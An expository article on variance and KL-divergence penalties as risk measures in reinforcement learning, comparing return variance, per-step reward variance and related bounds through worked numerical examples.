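# Variance and KL divergence from a prior policy as risk measures for accumulated reward in reinforcement learning

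## Accumulated reward in finite decision processes and the meaning of reliability

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The usual goal is to maximize the expected total reward, which is an average over possible runs. Two agents with the same expected reward can still differ greatly in how much their individual runs vary around it. Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, give the example of a commuter with an important early meeting, who may prefer a road that is slower on average to a highway where an overturned truck occasionally causes a huge delay.

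One remedy is to subtract a risk penalty from the expected reward. The penalty can be for variance, the risk measure Harry Markowitz brought into portfolio theory in 1952, or for departing from a prior policy (a reference way of behaving), as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020) treated both penalties in one framework and reported that they improve the reliability of reward accumulation. Whether they do depends on what the agent accumulates and on the meaning of "reliability", which is less settled than it looks.

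### The decision process and its return

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) has finitely many states and actions. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent observes the state s, picks an action a, receives a reward R, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A distribution μ gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward may be random, and r(s,a) is its expected value. Zhang and colleagues keep every reward between 0 and 1. This loses no generality, since shifting and rescaling bounded rewards doesn't change how policies rank by expected total reward.

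A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks one action per state, and randomised otherwise. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about a third, and the weights sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The return G is random because the starting state, the transitions, the rewards and possibly the policy's actions are random. An agent is risk-neutral if it maximises the expected return J(π) and ignores everything else about the distribution of G.

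A very small example will serve throughout. There is one state, and γ is 0.9. The action "safe" always pays 0.5. The action "risky" pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, independently at each step. Let q be the probability that the policy chooses risky. The expected reward per step is then

0.5(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.5 + 0.2q,

and since the discount weights add up to 10,

J = 5 + 2q.

This increases linearly with q, so the risk-neutral agent sets q = 1, takes the risk at every step, and expects 7, compared with 5 for the cautious policy. It would do the same even if the advantage were much smaller. If the risky action succeeded with probability 0.51, J would be 5 + 0.1q and the best q would still be 1.

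### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

Much of the theory becomes simpler if one stops thinking about policies and thinks about where policies spend their time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to 1, so d is a probability distribution. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, point out that (1 − γ)γᵗ is itself a probability distribution over time steps, the geometric one. Picture a run that one interrupts at a random moment drawn from that distribution: d gives the chances of finding the agent in each state and action. (Zhang and colleagues work with the unnormalised version, which is d divided by 1 − γ.)

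Expected return is linear in d. To show this, take the expectation of G term by term, which is legitimate because bounded rewards and γ < 1 make the sum converge:

J = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a).

Swapping the two sums collects all the time weights for each pair, and those weights are d(s,a)/(1 − γ). Hence

J = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a).

In the example, d(safe) = 1 − q and d(risky) = q, so the formula gives 10 × (0.5(1 − q) + 0.7q), as before.

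Not every distribution over state-action pairs is an occupancy measure, since an agent cannot spend time in a state that it has no way of reaching. The flow constraints express this. For every state s,

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′).

The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side is the part due to runs that start in s, plus the part that flows in from the previous step, discounted once. The equation follows from separating out the first time step in the definition of d. Summing over all states gives D = (1 − γ) + γD for the total mass D, so D = 1 without any further condition.

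The converse also holds, and it is what makes the change of view useful. Take any non-negative d that satisfies the flow constraints and set

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σₐ′ d(s,a′).

Zhang and colleagues prove that this policy has d as its occupancy measure. Multiplying the flow equation for s by π(a|s) gives a linear system for the entries of d. Because γ is below 1, the system has only one solution. The policy's true occupancy also solves the system, so it must equal d. The division fails in a state with zero mass, but the policy can take any action there without changing the occupancy, as *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes for processes of fixed length.

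Finding the best policy therefore means solving a linear programme that maximises Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) over all non-negative d satisfying the flow constraints. The feasible set is a polytope, a flat-sided body with finitely many corners. There is one equation per state, so a corner has at most as many positive entries as there are states. If every state has some chance of being the start, each state needs at least one positive entry, so every corner has exactly one action per state and corresponds to a deterministic policy. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, prove the corresponding result for long-run average cost with countably many states, and credit the finite case to earlier work by Derman and by Hordijk and Kallenberg.

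A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so a risk-neutral agent never needs to randomise. In the example, the polytope is the segment from q = 0 to q = 1, and the optimum is at q = 1. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that the optimal policy can be randomised when the problem has side constraints. It can also be randomised when the objective includes a curved penalty.

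The occupancy measure is also an average over runs, so it hides differences between runs that matter for risk. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) illustrates this with a three-state process. The agent starts in the first state, moves to the second or third, and stays there forever. If both moves are equally likely and γ = 0.9, d assigns the states 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, but each run has 0.9 in one of the two final states and 0 in the other. Suppose the second state gives a reward of 1 per step and the others give 0. The return is then either 9 or 0, with mean J = 4.5 and standard deviation 4.5. If a new coin toss instead picks the second or third state at every step, the state occupancy and J stay the same, but the standard deviation falls to about 1.

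Santos and colleagues show that the difference does not affect a policy's value when the objective is linear in d, as J is. It can change the value when the objective is nonlinear, so it matters whether a risk measure depends on the distribution of returns across runs or only on the averaged d.

### The penalised objective

Both of the charges under study fit one template:

maximise J(π) − c × risk(π),

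where the penalty weight c is a positive number. As c shrinks towards zero the risk-neutral problem comes back; as it grows, the agent gives up more expected return for each unit of risk avoided. The risk measure can be a property of the return, such as its variance, or a property of the occupancy measure, which is the kind Zhang and colleagues call "caution". If the measure is convex in d (its value at a blend of two occupancies never exceeds the same blend of the two values), the whole problem is a convex one, with no false peaks to trap an algorithm.

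The weight c can be interpreted only together with the measure it multiplies. Doubling every reward doubles J, quadruples the variance of the return, and leaves the KL divergence of a fixed policy from a fixed prior unchanged. Setting c = 1 for both penalties therefore does not make them comparable.

One can also maximise J subject to a ceiling on risk. Prashanth and Fu mostly take this approach, with costs in place of rewards. Their algorithms attach a multiplier to the risk term and adjust it during the search until the ceiling holds, so the multiplier replaces c and the user chooses the ceiling instead. The ceiling is often easier to choose because it directly limits a property of the outcomes, such as their variance, whereas c sets how much expected reward to give up for a given reduction in risk.

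### Four meanings of "reliable"

The template does not specify which risk measure to use, and the word "reliable" makes the choice harder because it covers at least four properties. A policy can easily have one of them and lack another.

The most literal meaning of reliability is a small spread of the return across runs. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure this for a fixed policy by running it many times and taking the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of performance. They distinguish this from the spread across separate training runs, which is a property of the learning algorithm more than of any one policy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, similarly test AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. They repeat each task several times, compute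 the success rate p, and score consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the runs all agree and 0 if half succeed. An agent that fails every time also scores 1. This is deliberate, because the metrics are meant to be independent of raw ability, but any measure of spread alone will rate consistent failure as highly as consistent success.

People who complain that a system is unreliable often mean that it falls short too often, which can be measured by the probability that the return drops below a required level. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) takes maximising the probability of reaching that level as its whole objective. It adds the return still needed to the state because the right action can depend on it. An agent far behind its target has reason to take risks that an agent close to its target has reason to avoid. A related measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average return over the worst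 few per cent of runs, so it also reflects how bad the failures are. Variance differs from both measures because it penalises unusually good runs as well as bad ones, an objection Prashanth and Fu raise in the case of investments.

Reliability can also mean that a new policy does no worse than a known baseline already in use. The simplest version compares expectations and requires J(π) ≥ J(baseline). Zhang and colleagues motivate their KL penalty this way, with a baseline learned from demonstrations. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) applies a similar requirement during training, where a learner should not suddenly lose performance it had already reached. The value of these requirements depends on the baseline, since a poor one is easy to match.

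Finally, a reliable policy may be one that spends little time in bad states, regardless of the reward it earns there. If B is the set of bad states, the share of time in B is the sum of d(s,a) over the states in B, which is linear in d and can therefore be included directly in the linear programme. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a penalty that keeps the agent inside a safe set for more than a chosen fraction of the time. But the share is an average over runs, so a share of 1% may mean that every run spends a little time in B or that one run in a hundred spends all its time there. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the rest.

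The results for the two pure policies in the running example are below. The shortfall figures for always-risky use a normal approximation corrected for skew.

| Property | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return J | 5 | 7 |
| Standard deviation of the return | 0 | 1.05 |
| Probability of a return below 5 | 0 | about 3.5% |
| Probability of a return below 6 | 100% | about 17% |
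| Expected return relative to an always-safe baseline | 0 | +2 |
| Discounted share of steps that pay nothing | 0 | 30% |

The two shortfall rows are the interesting ones. If the agent needs 5, safe is the reliable choice; if it needs 6, safe fails every time and the gamble is by far the more dependable option, although its spread is just as large as before. A penalty on spread cannot tell these cases apart, because the required level appears nowhere in it. (With a single state there are no bad states to avoid, so the last row counts unpaid steps instead.)

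### Chance and ignorance

All the figures in that table depend on the 0.7 being correct. In practice it is an estimate, perhaps from a handful of trials, and may be wrong. This second source of uncertainty behaves differently from chance within a known model.

Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, so its average is 0.7. Always-risky then has an expected return of 9 in one world and 5 in the other. The law of total variance splits the overall variance of the return into the average variance within each world, here about 0.9, and the variance between the worlds' expectations, here 4. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses this decomposition for autonomous driving. An agent that plugs in 0.7 computes a variance of 1.1 when the true total is 4.9, so it misses more than three quarters of the variance. The missing part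 does not average out over repeated runs, because every run takes place in the same world. More data would remove it but would not make the individual draws less random.

The problem is worse if the estimate is simply wrong. If the true probability is 0.4, always-risky earns 4 on average, less than safe. Yet the standard deviation of its return is 1.12, close to the 1.05 the agent calculated. A variance penalty based on the wrong model would therefore be nearly the right size for the spread, but it would not correct the error in the mean.

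Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, make the general argument using CVaR as the risk measure. A risk measure protects against bad outcomes under a given distribution, but that distribution is an estimate, and it is least reliable in the tail, where the measure is most sensitive. They therefore keep a set of distributions that the data leave plausible and choose the decision whose worst case over that set is best. In their experiments, which include reinforcement learning, this avoided catastrophic decisions and reduced expected performance only slightly.

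The agent may not know the true reward, just as it may not know the transitions. For example, if every failed gamble also breaks a piece of equipment and the reward omits this damage, then J is wrong. The variance, the shortfall probability and CVaR are wrong too, because they are all computed from the same recorded rewards. A prior policy may account for the damage better. If it comes from people who knew about the equipment and gambled rarely, their behavior reflects that knowledge, and an agent penalized for departing from it inherits some of what they knew.

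## Variance of the total reward and variance of the reward per step

In Markowitz's portfolio theory, an investor accepts more variance in an investment's return only in exchange for a higher mean. *Mean, Variance, and Probabilistic Criteria in Finite Markov Decision Processes* (White, 1988) calls this perhaps the best-known way to account for risk and surveys its use in sequential decisions. In the early 1970s, Mandl and Jaquette proposed using variance only to choose among policies that share the highest mean. *Mean Variance Optimality Criteria for Discounted Markov Decision Process* then treated mean and variance as a trade-off, counting both the variability of rewards within a period and the variability due to random transitions.

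Much of the appeal of variance is its convenience. *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (Ma, Ma and Xia, 2022) says variance is simple and a satisfactory proxy for other kinds of risk. But *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a measure of variability, not a risk measure in the strict sense. Adding a guaranteed 100 to every outcome leaves the variance unchanged.

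Luo and colleagues also give a formula, due to the statistician Corrado Gini, in which variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws. In a Markov decision process, the draws can be the returns of two complete runs, which gives the return variance, or two single rewards from the occupancy measure, which gives the per-step reward variance. White's survey already distinguishes the variance of the total discounted reward from the variance of the rewards in each period, and the two can differ greatly.

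### Return variance and Sobel's recursion

The return variance is

Var(G) = E[(G − J)²] = E[G²] − J².

Computing the variance of G directly would require the distribution of G over infinitely long runs. In *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Sobel (1982) showed that the variance satisfies a recursion similar to the one for the mean.

Under a fixed policy, let P(s′|s) be the probability that the agent moves from state s to state s′, v(s) the expected return from s, and W(s) the variance of that return. The return from s is R + γG′, where R is the first reward and G′ is the return from the next state s′. Because the process is Markov, R and G′ are independent given s′. The law of total variance then splits W(s) into two parts.

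The first part comes from the outcome of the first step. Given R and s′, the agent expects a total of R + γv(s′), and this varies with R and s′. Its mean is v(s), so its variance is

θ(s) = E[(R + γv(s′))²] − v(s)².

The second part is the randomness still to come after the first step. The variance of γG′ given s′ is γ²W(s′), because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Averaging over s′ and adding the two parts gives Sobel's formula:

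W(s) = θ(s) + γ² Σₛ′ P(s′|s) W(s′).

Sobel instead proves it through the distribution function of the return, and credits Daniel Heyman with observing that the conditional-variance argument is enough. In practice one solves two systems of linear equations, first for v with discount γ and then for W with discount γ². The matrices are invertible because γ is below 1.

Substituting the formula into itself again and again gives

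W(s) = E[θ(s₀) + γ²θ(s₁) + γ⁴θ(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

So the return variance is a discounted sum of the surprises at each step, with a discount factor of γ² instead of the γ used for the mean. At γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, compared with 10 for J. In the safe-or-risky example, an agent that always takes the risk has the same surprise at every step, θ = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so W = 0.21/0.19, or about 1.1.

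Sobel's W(s) assumes a known starting state. If the start is random, the expected return can already differ between starting states, and this adds a term:

Var(G) = Σₛ μ(s)W(s) + Var(v(s₀)).

The extra term is easy to forget and can be the whole of the variance, as an example below shows.

Recent papers still use the recursion. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) calls it the standard variance identity. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) derives it from the law of total variance for rewards that depend only on the state, and combines it with the fact that G lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A quantity within an interval of length L has variance at most L²/4, so the variance of the return is at most 1/(4(1 − γ)²), which is 25 at γ = 0.9.

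### Sobel's three-state example

Sobel illustrates the formula with γ = 0.5 and three states. State 1 gives a reward of 10 at every step forever, and state 2 gives 1.5 at every step forever. In state 3, the agent can either take a reward of 1.5 now and move to state 2, or wait. Waiting gives no reward and leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and back to state 3 with probability 0.8.

With γ = 0.5 the discount weights add up to 2, so v(1) = 20 and v(2) = 3. Settling for state 2 gives 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 with certainty. If the agent waits whenever it is in state 3, then

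v(3) = 0.5 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × v(3)),

which gives v(3) = 10/3. Waiting is slightly better on average.

There is no randomness in states 1 and 2, so θ and W are zero there. In state 3,

θ(3) = 0.25 × (0.2 × 20² + 0.8 × (10/3)²) − (10/3)² = 11.11.

The recursion is now W(3) = 11.11 + 0.25 × 0.8 × W(3), so W(3) = 11.11/0.8 = 13.89.

One can check this without the recursion. The agent reaches state 1 after k waits with probability 0.2 × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹, and its return is then 20 × 0.5ᵏ. Summing the squared returns, weighted by their probabilities, gives E[G²] = 25, so the variance is again 25 − (10/3)² ≈ 13.89.

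The standard deviation is therefore 3.7, while the mean rises by only 0.333. The distribution is also very skewed. Waiting beats the certain 3 only when the agent gets out within two waits, which happens 36% of the time. A risk-neutral agent still waits. An agent that subtracts c times the return variance prefers the certain 3 when c exceeds 0.333/13.89, or about 0.024. This comparison is simple with two policies, but Sobel also found that the usual method of improving a policy step by step can fail when variance is part of the objective.

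### The variance of a single reward

The per-step reward variance depends on the occupancy measure d. The average reward under d is m = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), which equals (1 − γ)J. The variance is the mean squared reward minus the squared mean:

per-step variance = Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) E[R²|s,a] − m².

An equivalent form, (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ(Rₜ − m)²], adds up the squared deviations along a run and discounts them like rewards.

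The per-step variance has to be computed from the squares of the actual rewards. In the safe-or-risky example, the mean reward and mean squared reward of always-risky are both 0.7, so its per-step variance is 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21. Squaring the expected reward r(s,a) instead would give 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, and the gamble would look as safe as the sure payment. Many papers avoid this problem by assuming that the state and action determine the reward.

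White points out that when a process runs forever without discounting, the average reward per period usually settles to a fixed number. The variance of that average is then zero, but variation from one period to the next may still matter. Ma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to be safe at every point on the road, not just on balance over the whole trip. A bank likewise has to watch its positions day by day. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues also penalize the variance of the reward per step.

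Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, named this quantity "reward volatility" and wrote that they were analysing it "for the first time". That is too strong. White's survey describes earlier work by Filar and Lee in which a weighted reward

(1 − α)R − α(R − r)²

replaces the reward R of each period, where r is the policy's own long-run average reward and α sets the weight on risk. The long-run average of the squared term is exactly the variance of a single reward, with the long-run share of time in each state-action pair in the role of d.

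Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989) then published *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, which penalises variability in the stream of rewards under both the long-run average and the discounted criterion. They formulate both problems as nonlinear programmes over state-action frequencies, which in the discounted case are occupancy measures. Several papers continued this work in the early 1990s. *Mean-Variance Tradeoffs in an Undiscounted MDP* looks for policies under which the stationary distribution of the reward has a high mean and a low variance. *On Finding Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Chains* covers several one-period mean-variance criteria with a single mathematical programme. *Variability Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* notes that even "variability in the stream of rewards" has two definitions, which generally disagree.

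Bisi and colleagues could still be credited with the discounted measure, since the clear precedent is for the long-run average. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021) credit them this way in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. White's description of Filar and Lee's discounted penalty also leaves open that it may use a separate mean for each period, whereas Bisi and colleagues use one mean throughout.

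This hardly makes the measure new, though, because of an equivalence that Zhang, Liu and Whiteson mention. Consider a modified process that at each step continues as usual with probability γ and otherwise jumps back to a fresh starting state. Then d is the long-run share of time that this process spends in each state-action pair, and the flow constraints from the previous section are its balance equations. So the discounted per-step variance is Filar and colleagues' long-run variance, applied to a process with restarts. Bisi and colleagues, who do not cite the 1989 paper, have a better claim to the gradient-based algorithm they built on the measure and to the inequality that connects the measure to the return variance.

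### How one variance bounds the other

The inequality, Lemma 1 in Bisi and colleagues, is

Var(G) ≤ per-step variance / (1 − γ)².

The factor (1 − γ)² appears because G is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that total 1/(1 − γ), whereas the per-step variance is the variance of a single reward.

The proof is short. Since the weights γᵗ sum to 1/(1 − γ), subtracting m from every reward subtracts J from the return:

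G − J = Σₜ γᵗ(Rₜ − m).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the weights times the weighted sum of the squares. Hence

(G − J)² ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) Σₜ γᵗ(Rₜ − m)².

Taking expectations turns the left side into Var(G). On the right, the expected sum is the per-step variance divided by 1 − γ, and this gives the lemma. (Bisi and colleagues first expand the squares and then apply the same inequality to the uncentred rewards.)

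The law of total variance gives more, because it also tells us the size of the gap. Picture again a run interrupted at a random moment, drawn according to the discount weights. The reward at that moment has the per-step variance. Within any one run, the average of this reward over the possible moments is (1 − γ)G. Therefore

per-step variance = (1 − γ)² Var(G) + average variance within a run.

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the lemma again. The bound is exact only if the reward is constant within each run, though it may differ between runs. The more the reward varies within a run, the looser the bound becomes.

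The bound is very loose in the safe-or-risky example. At q = 1 it is 0.21/0.01 = 21, while the true return variance is about 1.1, because the rewards are independent and good and bad steps largely cancel over a run. Whenever rewards are independent and identically distributed, the bound is too high by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99.

Relying on the bound can reduce the reward a user gets. Suppose a user wants a return variance of at most 2. Always-risky satisfies this comfortably and earns 7. To guarantee the limit through the lemma, the user has to keep the per-step variance below 0.02. The per-step variance at a general q is 0.25q − 0.04q², so the agent may gamble on only about 8% of steps, and it earns about 5.16.

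Zhang, Liu and Whiteson nevertheless recommend the per-step variance as a proxy for the return variance, mainly because it is easier to optimise. They acknowledge that a policy that minimises one may not minimise the other. In a simulated portfolio task, Bisi and colleagues got almost the same trade-off between mean and return variance whichever of the two variances they penalised. But this is only one task, and it is easy to construct a process where the proxy is useless.

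### Three policies that look the same per step

Take two states, G (good) and B (bad). Each step in G gives a reward of 1, and each step in B gives 0. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and at each step it can stay or switch. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go to G and stay there, but three others are more instructive: always stay, stay or switch with equal probability, and always switch.

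Under each of the three policies, the agent is equally likely to be in G or B at every time step. Each policy has J = 5 and a mean reward of 0.5 per step. Since the rewards are 0 or 1, the per-step variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for all three.

An agent that always stays gets a return of 10 if it starts in G and 0 if it starts in B. Its return variance is therefore 25, the maximum possible with rewards between 0 and 1 at this discount factor. Nothing random happens after the start, so Sobel's W is zero in both states and all the variance comes from the extra term for the random start.

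If an agent moves at random, its reward at each step is an independent coin toss, so its return variance is 0.25/0.19, or about 1.32. The recursion gives the same variance. Since v(G) = 5.5 and v(B) = 4.5, θ = 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025 and W ≈ 1.07 in both states. The random start adds 0.25, which brings the total to about 1.32.

An agent that always switches receives rewards of either 1, 0, 1, 0, … or 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The return is 5.26 for the first sequence and 4.74 for the second, so its variance is about 0.07.

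| Policy | J | Per-step variance | Average variance within a run | Return variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 25 |
| Move at random | 5 | 0.25 | 0.237 | 1.32 |
| Always switch | 5 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.07 |
| One coin toss at the start between always stay and always switch | 5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 12.5 |

The reason is the correlation between rewards at different times, which Bisi and colleagues say their measure leaves out. Written out in full, the return variance is

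Var(G) = Σₜ Σᵤ γᵗ⁺ᵘ Cov(Rₜ, Rᵤ).

Under always stay, every reward in a run is the same and all the covariances are 0.25. Under random movement, the covariances between different times are zero. Under always switch, they alternate in sign and almost cancel. The per-step variance leaves out these covariances, so all three policies would score 5 − 0.25c for any penalty weight c. An agent limited to these three policies could therefore end up with the largest spread in total reward as easily as the smallest.

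The first three policies have different occupancy measures because d also records actions. Always stay has all its mass on staying, and always switch has all its mass on switching. Someone who knew the transition probabilities could therefore recover each policy from its d and apply Sobel's formula. This does not work for the agent in the last row of the table, which tosses a coin once, at the start, and from then on either always stays or always switches. Its return variance is 12.5, compared with 1.32 for random movement, but both have an occupancy measure of 0.25 for each of the four state-action pairs, so no function of d can distinguish between them. White makes the general point that to express the variance of the total discounted reward through state-action probabilities, one has to add the reward collected so far to the state.

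### Swings without uncertainty

At the opposite extreme, the return has no variance but the rewards still vary from step to step. Bisi and colleagues use a deterministic process with two actions, a and b, where repeating either action gives a return of exactly zero. Rewards that alternate between −1 and +1/γ under a, and between −10 and +10/γ under b, reproduce their figures. Each loss is followed one step later by a gain just large enough to cancel it after discounting. The return variance is zero for both actions because every run is the same. The per-step variances are 1/γ for a and 100/γ for b, or about 1.1 and 111 at γ = 0.9.

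An agent that penalises return variance is indifferent between a and b, while one that penalises per-step variance prefers a. Bisi and colleagues then change the rewards so that b earns more than a by an arbitrarily small amount. The return-variance agent now always chooses b, accepting a loss of 10 every other step for a negligible gain. The per-step agent may still choose a, depending on its penalty weight. They conclude that return variance can fail to capture short-term risk.

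Whether this is a fault depends on who bears the losses. A trader with a daily loss limit may have to stop trading before collecting the +10/γ. But it is odd to speak of risk when nothing is uncertain. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), including Bisi's co-author Edoardo Vittori, argue in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* that a reward path known in advance is not risky in any financially meaningful sense, whatever its shape. Their practical example is the sale of a large holding. The sales push down the price of what is left, so the expected losses are largest at the beginning, when most of the holding is unsold. A penalty on per-step variance would make the agent distort its selling plan to even out the losses.

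Their remedy is to measure each reward against the expected reward for its own time step, where Bisi and colleagues use a single mean for all steps. In the notation used here, and scaled to match the per-step variance, the new measure is

timed variance = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Var(Rₜ).

It can't exceed the per-step variance, because the mean of Rₜ is the centre that minimises the expected squared deviation at time t. And when the length of a run is fixed or infinite, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument still works with the new centres. Cacciamani and colleagues prove both inequalities, which together give

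Var(G) ≤ timed variance / (1 − γ)² ≤ per-step variance / (1 − γ)².

The timed variance of the deterministic process is zero, like its return variance, so predictable swings no longer count as risk. However, the timed variance does not capture correlation between rewards at different steps. In the two-state process, each Rₜ on its own is a fair coin toss under every policy in the table, so the timed variance is 0.25 for all of them.

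## What a variance penalty does to the chosen policy

A low return variance is worth having because it limits how often a run can end far below the mean. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives the limit. For any margin λ > 0,

P(G ≤ J − λ) ≤ Var(G) / (Var(G) + λ²).

*The Variance of Thought* (2026) has a short proof of Cantelli's bound. Let X = J − G be the shortfall, which has mean zero. For any u > 0, if X is at least λ, then (X + u)² is at least (λ + u)². By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The mean of (X + u)² is Var(G) + u², so the probability that X is at least λ is at most (Var(G) + u²)/(λ + u)². This is smallest at u = Var(G)/λ, where it equals Var(G)/(Var(G) + λ²).

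In the safe-or-risky example, always-risky has J = 7 and a return variance of about 1.1. The bound on the probability of a return of 5 or less is then 1.1/(1.1 + 4), or about 22%, while the true probability is about 3.5%. For a return of 6 or less, the bound is 53% and the true probability is about 17%. The bound is loose because it must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, including one that pays 5 with probability 22% and about 7.55 otherwise. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that no bound using only the mean and variance can be tighter.

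One can also turn the inequality around. To guarantee that the return ends at or below a level ℓ in at most a share ε of runs, it is enough that

J − ℓ ≥ √(1/ε − 1) × standard deviation of G.

At ε = 5%, the mean has to be 4.36 standard deviations above ℓ. If the return were normally distributed, 1.64 would be enough. Tangri and Calliess accept this extra caution because they can estimate the mean and variance from all the runs, whereas counting failures relies on only a few runs when failures are rare. They built the condition into a learning algorithm, with accumulated cost in place of reward. In their three test environments, it was the only method that reliably kept the failure probability within its limit during training.

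The bound depends on both J and the variance, so reducing the variance can make shortfalls more likely if it also lowers J. Suppose the agent in the example gambles on half of its steps instead of all of them. Its return variance falls from 1.1 to 0.6, but its mean return falls from 7 to 6. The bound on the probability of a return of 5 or less rises from 22% to 38%, and the actual probability rises from about 3.5% to about 10%.

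### Gains that count as risk

Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a fair coin toss that gives either 0.5 or 1. The toss never gives less than the certain reward, and half the time it gives twice as much. Its mean is 0.75 and its variance is 0.25² = 0.0625, so its penalised score, the mean minus c times the variance, is 0.75 − 0.0625c. The certain reward has no variance and scores 0.5, so the agent turns down the toss when c exceeds 4.

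Economists call a preference monotone if it never ranks an option below one that pays the same or less in every case. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example by Maccheroni and co-authors with four equally likely cases. One option pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the other pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. At c = 1 their scores are 1.25 and about 0.56, so the agent prefers the option that pays less.

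Wang and colleagues also give the point at which extra reward starts to hurt. Adding a small amount to the payoff in one case changes the score in proportion to

1 − 2c × (payoff − mean).

This is negative if the payoff is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. If we replace the prize of 1 in the coin toss with 0.5 + x, where x is a bonus, the score is 0.5 + x/2 − cx²/4, which is highest at x = 1/c. At c = 4, the best bonus is therefore 0.25, and a bonus of 0.5 gives the same score as no bonus.

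Penalising the standard deviation instead of the variance does not help. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) points out that neither penalty is monotone, and in the coin toss the agent refuses the better option once the weight on the standard deviation exceeds 1. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean by the standard deviation, has the same defect. In *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025) compare an investment that pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with one that pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4, all equally likely. The first has the higher ratio, although the second never pays less. An investor who holds the second can get a higher ratio than the first investment's by giving away 0.9 whenever the second pays 2.4.

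Their remedy lets the investor set aside any part of the payoff before the mean-variance score is computed, and gives each option the best score obtainable this way. In effect, this caps the payoff. More reward then never lowers the score, but it may not raise it. In the four-case example the cap is 2.5 for both options, so they tie. Wang and colleagues find the tie unsatisfactory and modify the score again so that the better option scores higher.

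### Refusing reward after a lucky start

In a process with several steps, an agent can reduce the variance of its accumulated reward by using later choices to offset earlier luck. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early rewards "may actively seek to incur losses" later.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a two-stage example in which the best policy under a variance constraint depends on past rewards. The agent can quit with nothing or accept a coin toss that pays 0 or 1. After the toss, it can take a further reward of 1 or decline it. The variance of the total reward must be zero. A policy that doesn't depend on the result of the toss has to quit at the start, because neither later choice removes the variance. With a policy that does, the agent can take the further reward after a 0 and decline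 it after a 1, so the total is always 1.

They use the example to show that an agent can achieve more under a limit on variance if it knows its past rewards. But the agent uses this knowledge to turn down a free reward. After winning the toss, it could have taken the 1 and finished with 2.

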